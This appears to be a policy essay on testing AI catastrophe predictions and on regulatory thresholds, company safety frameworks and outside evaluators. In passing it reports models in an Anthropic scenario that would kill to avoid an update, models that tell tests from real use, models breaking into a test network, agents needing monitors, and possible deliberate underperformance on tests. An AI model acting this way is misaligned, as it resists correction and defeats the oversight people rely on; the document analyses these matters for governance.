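Critics add that good long-range forecasts usually include predictions about the time in between. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where it will appear in the sky next month. If it appears somewhere else, the forecast is wrong. Climate models project average temperatures for 2040 and 2070 as well as 2100, though they can't predict the weather on a particular day. If a forecaster expects an epidemic to grow from 1,000 cases to a million in ten weeks by doubling every week, there should be about 32,000 cases after five weeks, and the forecaster should reconsider if there are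 only 2,000.

We can't expect a theory of AI catastrophe to predict everything that happens before the catastrophe, but it should predict the things its own reasoning depends on. If the reasoning is that training produces motives nobody intended, those motives should have some effect on models too weak to be dangerous. The more confident someone is of the outcome, the more reasonable it is to ask for such predictions. A person who says only that superintelligence might be dangerous, and that we should be careful, needs far less evidence than one who says that it will kill everyone.

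#### Testing one theory against another

Some defenders of these predictions say that falsifiability is a relation between theories. Evidence tests a theory against a rival only if the two predict different things. Suppose a pessimist expects AI to become steadily more useful, with occasional scandals, until it kills everyone in 2045. An optimist expects the same progress and scandals but no catastrophe. Everything that happens before 2045 fits both views equally well, so it doesn't support optimism over pessimism, and the optimist's view is as untested as the pessimist's.

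This is a good answer to anyone who treats each uneventful year as a refutation of the pessimist. It works less well for a pessimist who, unlike the one in the example, names no year. Cappelen and colleagues' second premise has a horizon of a few thousand years, which is hardly better than naming no year.

Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about both whether a catastrophe will occur and what will happen before then. For example, some expect models to become easier to control as they improve, while others expect the opposite. These predictions concern the next few years, so people who disagree could look together for evidence of which is right.

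### Looking for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a search in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 22 people spent eight weeks on it. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in fields related to AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

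At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed mostly about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance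 of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The participants were asked to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute. The most useful cruxes would resolve by 2030.

#### How to measure a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. "Value of information" is how much one person expects to learn from the answer, and "value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer should bring two people's views. The following example is invented, and the institute's own formulas may differ in detail. Two forecasters consider whether testers will find a certain dangerous capability by 2030.

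| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 20% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, if yes | 24% | 0.3% | 23.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, if no | 14% | 0.05% | about 14 points |

The concerned forecaster would move by 4 points after a yes (60% likely) and 6 points after a no (40% likely), an average of 4.8 points. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a 20% chance of moving the same forecaster by 80 points and an 80% chance of moving them by 20 points, an average of 32. By this simple measure, the question is 15% as informative as the oracle.

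If we set the probability of a yes at 40%, the average of their estimates, the expected gap between the two once the question is answered is 0.4 × 23.7 + 0.6 × 14, or about 17.9 points. The question should therefore narrow the gap by about 2 points, or 10%.

A yes would widen the gap between the two estimates in percentage points, even though it would triple the sceptic's estimate and raise the other forecaster's by only a fifth. The gap shrinks on average only because the two disagree about how likely a yes is. If they agreed, the expected gap would stay the same, because each forecaster's current estimate is an average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no.

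In the real project, one of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. At least half of the people in each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as an oracle. The groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned participants' questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

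Evidence might still help resolve the dispute, despite the small figure. If one question could be expected to settle it, the participants would probably have disagreed less to begin with. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the project didn't measure how the answers were related. The figure also comes from only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it is a rough guide to what anyone else would conclude.

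#### The dangerous-capabilities question in late 2026

One of the strongest cruxes for both the sceptics and the concerned group was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be less worried if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

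The question has until 2030 to resolve, and some of the evidence so far points towards yes. AISI, which does similar work to METR, found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardened network in every run they finished. A system would need something like this dangerous capability to copy itself to other people's computers. In Anthropic's scenario, most of the models would kill to avoid an update, which is relevant to shutdown.

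These results fall short of the example in the question. Breaking into a network with no defenders doesn't show that a model could copy itself elsewhere, pay for computing power and keep running while people tried to stop it. Anthropic's scenario tested what models would try to do, not whether they could succeed. A judge who went by the words "dangerous capabilities" might answer yes today, while one who required self-copying and resistance to shutdown would want a test of the whole sequence.

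An answer of "no" in 2030 would also need careful interpretation, because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The institute could learn something sooner by asking the same 22 people for new estimates now and checking whether their estimates have changed in the way they said in 2023 they would.

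## What regulators can require and check

Regulators have to decide what AI companies must do long before anyone can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They usually set a threshold, a level at which a company has to act, for example by testing a model or reporting it to the government. Current laws and proposals set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, for what the model can do, or for the harm it might cause. Computing power is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, but it is the least direct measure of the harm regulators want to prevent.

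### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

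operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (word-piece) in the training text, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter to make a prediction and about 4 more to calculate how its parameters should change. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

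An inspector can check this figure without running the model. If the company used 10,000 chips for 104 days, and each chip averaged 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the total is again about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that reported a tenth of that would have to explain why its electricity bills were too high for the computation it reported.

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that thresholds based on training computation may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

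If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2026, and a model that had it could stay far below the threshold. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push more models over the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

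The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The text in force in late July 2026 still had the old threshold.

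Companies can contest the presumption with evidence about what their model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in *Annex XIII*, such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set. The threshold is therefore a screen, a quick way to choose which models deserve a detailed examination. That seems to be its best use, since a screen's mistakes are acceptable as long as someone has the power and the staff to correct them.

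### Capability

*AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces a definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Because the most advanced models may improve over the year, a model that would qualify if released in January might not qualify if released in December.

One could defend this because a model gives criminals little uplift if they already have a better one, but that defence fails if the better models have strong safeguards and the new one has none.

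Regulators also need a way to decide whether one model matches another. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a measure based on many benchmarks. According to *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the method uses principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. An outsider could calculate the result from published scores. But like any general factor, it could give an unremarkable score to a model that was average overall but outstanding at virology.

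A regulator concerned about particular hazards can set a capability threshold for each one, such as the ability to find serious flaws in well-defended software. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is much easier than showing that it hasn't.

Checking either claim requires access to the model. The Commission has been able to demand that access since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission's AI Office has few people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a small unit for the riskiest models and an even smaller pool of independent evaluators who could assess them. It cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff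 by 2030.

### Expected harm

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). A threshold for expected harm would put a number on that combination, such as "no more than a 1% chance per year of an attack costing over $1 billion". None of the main AI laws sets such a threshold.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest. Jackson and colleagues point out that it requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that researchers disagree about what qualifies. An official can check that a company built a risk model and explained its assumptions. But quantitative risk models can produce very different totals depending on which reasonable inputs are used, so the official can't easily tell whether the company's total is right.

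California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", or how much a model must contribute to an attack to "materially contribute".

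The limit applies to a "single incident", so if criminals used a model for 10,000 ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each, no attack would come near it, even though the total damage would be $20 billion.

New York's RAISE Act would originally have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. One remaining difference is that companies have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident in New York and usually 15 days in California.

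### One model under these rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Osprey with the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations calculated above. It trains Osprey partly on a stronger model's answers. Osprey is as good as any model at finding software flaws and mediocre at almost everything else. The company estimates a 2% chance per year that criminals will use it in a single attack costing more than $1 billion, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

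| Rule | Condition | Result for Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Over the threshold |
| EU "high-impact capabilities" | Matches the most advanced models | Yes for software flaws, no for average ability |
| EU Code of Practice | "State of the art" risk modelling | The company has to produce an estimate, but no fixed limit applies |
| California and New York | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Below the threshold |

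The state laws define catastrophic harm most concretely, but they don't cover Osprey because they apply only to models above a computing threshold ten times the EU's. If the company doubled both the parameters and the training text, the total computation would rise to 1.44 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the laws would apply, even if the new model were no better at finding flaws.

In Europe, the company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Osprey is mediocre overall. The outcome would depend on how the Commission weighed one dangerous ability against many ordinary ones. If the company broke the rules, it could be fined at most $60 million, which is 6% of the damage from a $1 billion attack.

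### Bans on superintelligence

Some American politicians want to regulate intelligence itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they unveiled the bill three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the first part of the definition as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. A system that equals the median adult at most office tasks would meet the summary's wording but not Roll Call's. Neither version specifies which humans to compare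 the system with or how many tasks make a broad range, which developers would want to know because the summary proposes up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that others include the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

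The sponsors have a good reason for banning precursors. If superintelligence could escape human control, nobody could safely build it to see whether it met the definition, so a useful ban has to apply earlier. Several of the traits are also easier to test than superintelligence. For example, a single confirmed break-in shows that a model can hack into computers.

But the traits are broad. Osprey would be illegal because it can hack. Read loosely, "deceive humans" could even cover the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which some interrogators took for a person. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, because the bill's sponsors have said that current AI can already automate research. Supporters might welcome that result, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A narrower law would need a measurable threshold for each trait, which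 might be, for example, letting a research team reach a set benchmark score in half the usual time.

How exact a definition needs to be depends on how it will be used. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as AI with the *potential* to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, which is looser still. But BillTrack50 says the bill would set up a committee to study what AGI could mean for national defence, with requirements that expire at the end of 2027. A mistake about what counts as AGI would make the committee's report less useful but would not send anyone to prison.

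### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies have also tried to write AGI into a contract. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so billions of dollars depended on the meaning of the term. Willison (2026) traces the clause through several versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which leaves a lot open to dispute. According to press reports from 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition was operational, because accountants can estimate profits, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre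 chatbot with a billion users, or earn nothing from a brilliant system that it gives away.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can consider much more than a profit figure, but its decision depends on who is on it. The companies also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

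OpenAI and Microsoft had good legal advice and strong incentives to define AGI well, but their current terms no longer depend on AGI and use fixed dates instead. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Company frameworks

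AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one.

Many of these levels use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. In the laboratory trial with novices, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. That is over the threshold if "meaningful" means any increase, but below it if "meaningful" means a doubling. The trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a doubling.

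Companies can also revise their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it recommended for the whole industry. Taking rivals into account makes some sense, because one company's restraint may achieve little if its customers move to a careless competitor. But it makes a framework less informative to outsiders, who can't tell what a company will do without predicting what its rivals will do.

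*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, organisations decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. It warns that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with this process and may undermine it. A risk threshold that a company can move after seeing the results gives outsiders little protection.

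California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. An official can then compare what a company did with what it promised. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

### The argument that a model is too weak

The simplest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it can't do the damage. This inability argument has three steps:

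1. Nobody could use the model to cause a certain disaster unless it could do a certain task.
2. Skilled testers tried hard to get the model to do the task, and failed.
3. The model therefore doesn't add to the risk of that disaster.

The argument is attractive because it turns a question about risk into one about capability. In a risk model that multiplies attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage, an AI model that increases none of the four adds no damage. A company that can show this doesn't need to know how many criminals there are or how well its filters would stop them.

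The first step can fail if the model helps in a way the testers didn't consider. A model that can't write an exploit may still write convincing phishing emails, which could draw more gangs into the business. The second step relies on a failed test, which shows only that the testers didn't find a way to succeed.

The inability argument also stops holding once models improve enough. Suppose an attack requires a model that can complete 40-hour tasks, and the best model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours. That gap is two doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A company that relies on this argument therefore needs to repeat its tests often and prepare safeguards while its models are still too weak to need them.

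For some hazards, leading companies can no longer use the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its framework, in one of its models. Later OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network in every completed run.

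Failing to rule out a capability is different from finding it, but in either case the company can no longer argue that its system is safe because it lacks that capability. It now has to provide evidence about the links between capability and harm, which the company could ignore while it relied on that argument.

#### What has to replace it

For misuse, the main evidence is about safeguards. Suppose that, when tested separately, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get through. But if every disguise that fools the model also fools the filter, 10% get through. Separate scores can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to attack the whole system.

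Safeguards of this kind don't help once a company has published a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The company would then have to show that criminals gain little from the model or that potential victims can defend themselves. A thief who steals unpublished weights can remove the safeguards too, so a company that relies on safeguards also needs good security.

An AI agent can also cause harm on its own initiative, so the company needs evidence about how often the agent misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. If an agent attempts something harmful in 1 out of 10,000 tasks and does a billion tasks a day, it makes 100,000 harmful attempts a day. A monitor that catches 95% of them would miss 5,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attempt can do, which is hard to estimate.

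### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that governments face because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The EU's computing threshold illustrates the first problem, since it dates from 2023 and has outlasted the models it was designed for. Waiting is risky because a law can take years to pass and enforce, and at the recent pace, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

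Part of the dilemma disappears when we consider how much a rule costs. A rule is worth having if

p × r × D > C

where p is the annual chance of a disaster without the rule, r is the share of that chance which the rule removes, D is the damage and C is the rule's annual cost. The next table applies this to a disaster that would cost $10 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Annual cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the annual chance is above |
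|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | $500,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Outside testing before release | $100 million | 50% | 2% |
| A general pause | $50 billion | 100% | 500% |

Suppose experts put the annual chance of the disaster between 0.1% and 10%. Reporting is worth its cost across nearly the whole range, so a government can require it before the experts agree. Outside testing is harder to decide on because it is worth its cost only if the chance is above 2%. That threshold is well inside the range, so better evidence could change the decision.

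On these figures, the pause would not be justified even if the disaster were certain. It would make sense only to prevent something far worse. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, the pause would break even at a probability of 0.5%. Arguments about pauses therefore tend to depend on the probability of an enormous catastrophe, which is the hardest number to test.

Supporters of precaution reply that a government can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse some harms, such as an epidemic. They add that the evidence may never become conclusive, since the clearest proof that a system can cause a catastrophe would be that it had caused one. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so waiting could make the evidence less reliable.

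Opponents answer that costly rules harm people too, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that AI could have helped to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against basing policy on extinction probabilities also applies here. Rules can be hard to repeal once officials and companies have built their work around them.

#### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, but anyone can sell a new kind of chair, and it is usually up to a customer or an official to show that it is dangerous. The laboratory trial is too weak to show whether a developer's model would double novices' success rate, so the release would be blocked if the developer had to prove that it wouldn't, and allowed if a regulator had to prove that it would.

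Lawyers separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It seems fair to give developers the burden of producing evidence, since they have the models, the test results and the records of misuse. The burden of persuasion should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A government that wants to delay one release for a month needs much less proof than one that wants to stop a whole field of research. The EU's presumption combines the two burdens reasonably. A company whose model meets the computing threshold must produce evidence, and it can then argue from what the model can do.

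### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

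Regulators can easily check how long a company waited, but someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one, and capability has no agreed scale. A law could define the term as a doubling of the time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, although companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tasks. The wait is shorter than the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so it would give evaluators time to examine a model without stopping progress for long.

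David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. A large company could support such a rule because it keeps out competitors.

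But we can't tell from Amodei's possible motives whether the rules would reduce risk. The charge is more useful as a prediction about who would bear the costs, which legislators can check by reading the bill. They can also address it by exempting small companies, as California does by limiting its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, an exempt company may still train a dangerous model.

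### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have already let outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

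Embedded evaluators can check what a published test score leaves out. An argument that a model is unable to do something depends on how hard the testers tried to get it to do it. Someone inside the company can see which prompts and how much computing power the testers used, and whether they stopped as soon as the model failed. An insider can also examine models that the company uses internally and never releases. Laws triggered by a public release could miss these models.

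Anthropic compared its arrangement to resident examiners at banks. The comparison is helpful, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to publish findings that would end that permission. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office has a legal right to demand access but too few experts to use it fully. A law could let a regulator choose embedded evaluators and give them the right to stay and to report directly to the regulator. They should also be free to disclose that a company has redacted something, so that readers know when a report is incomplete.
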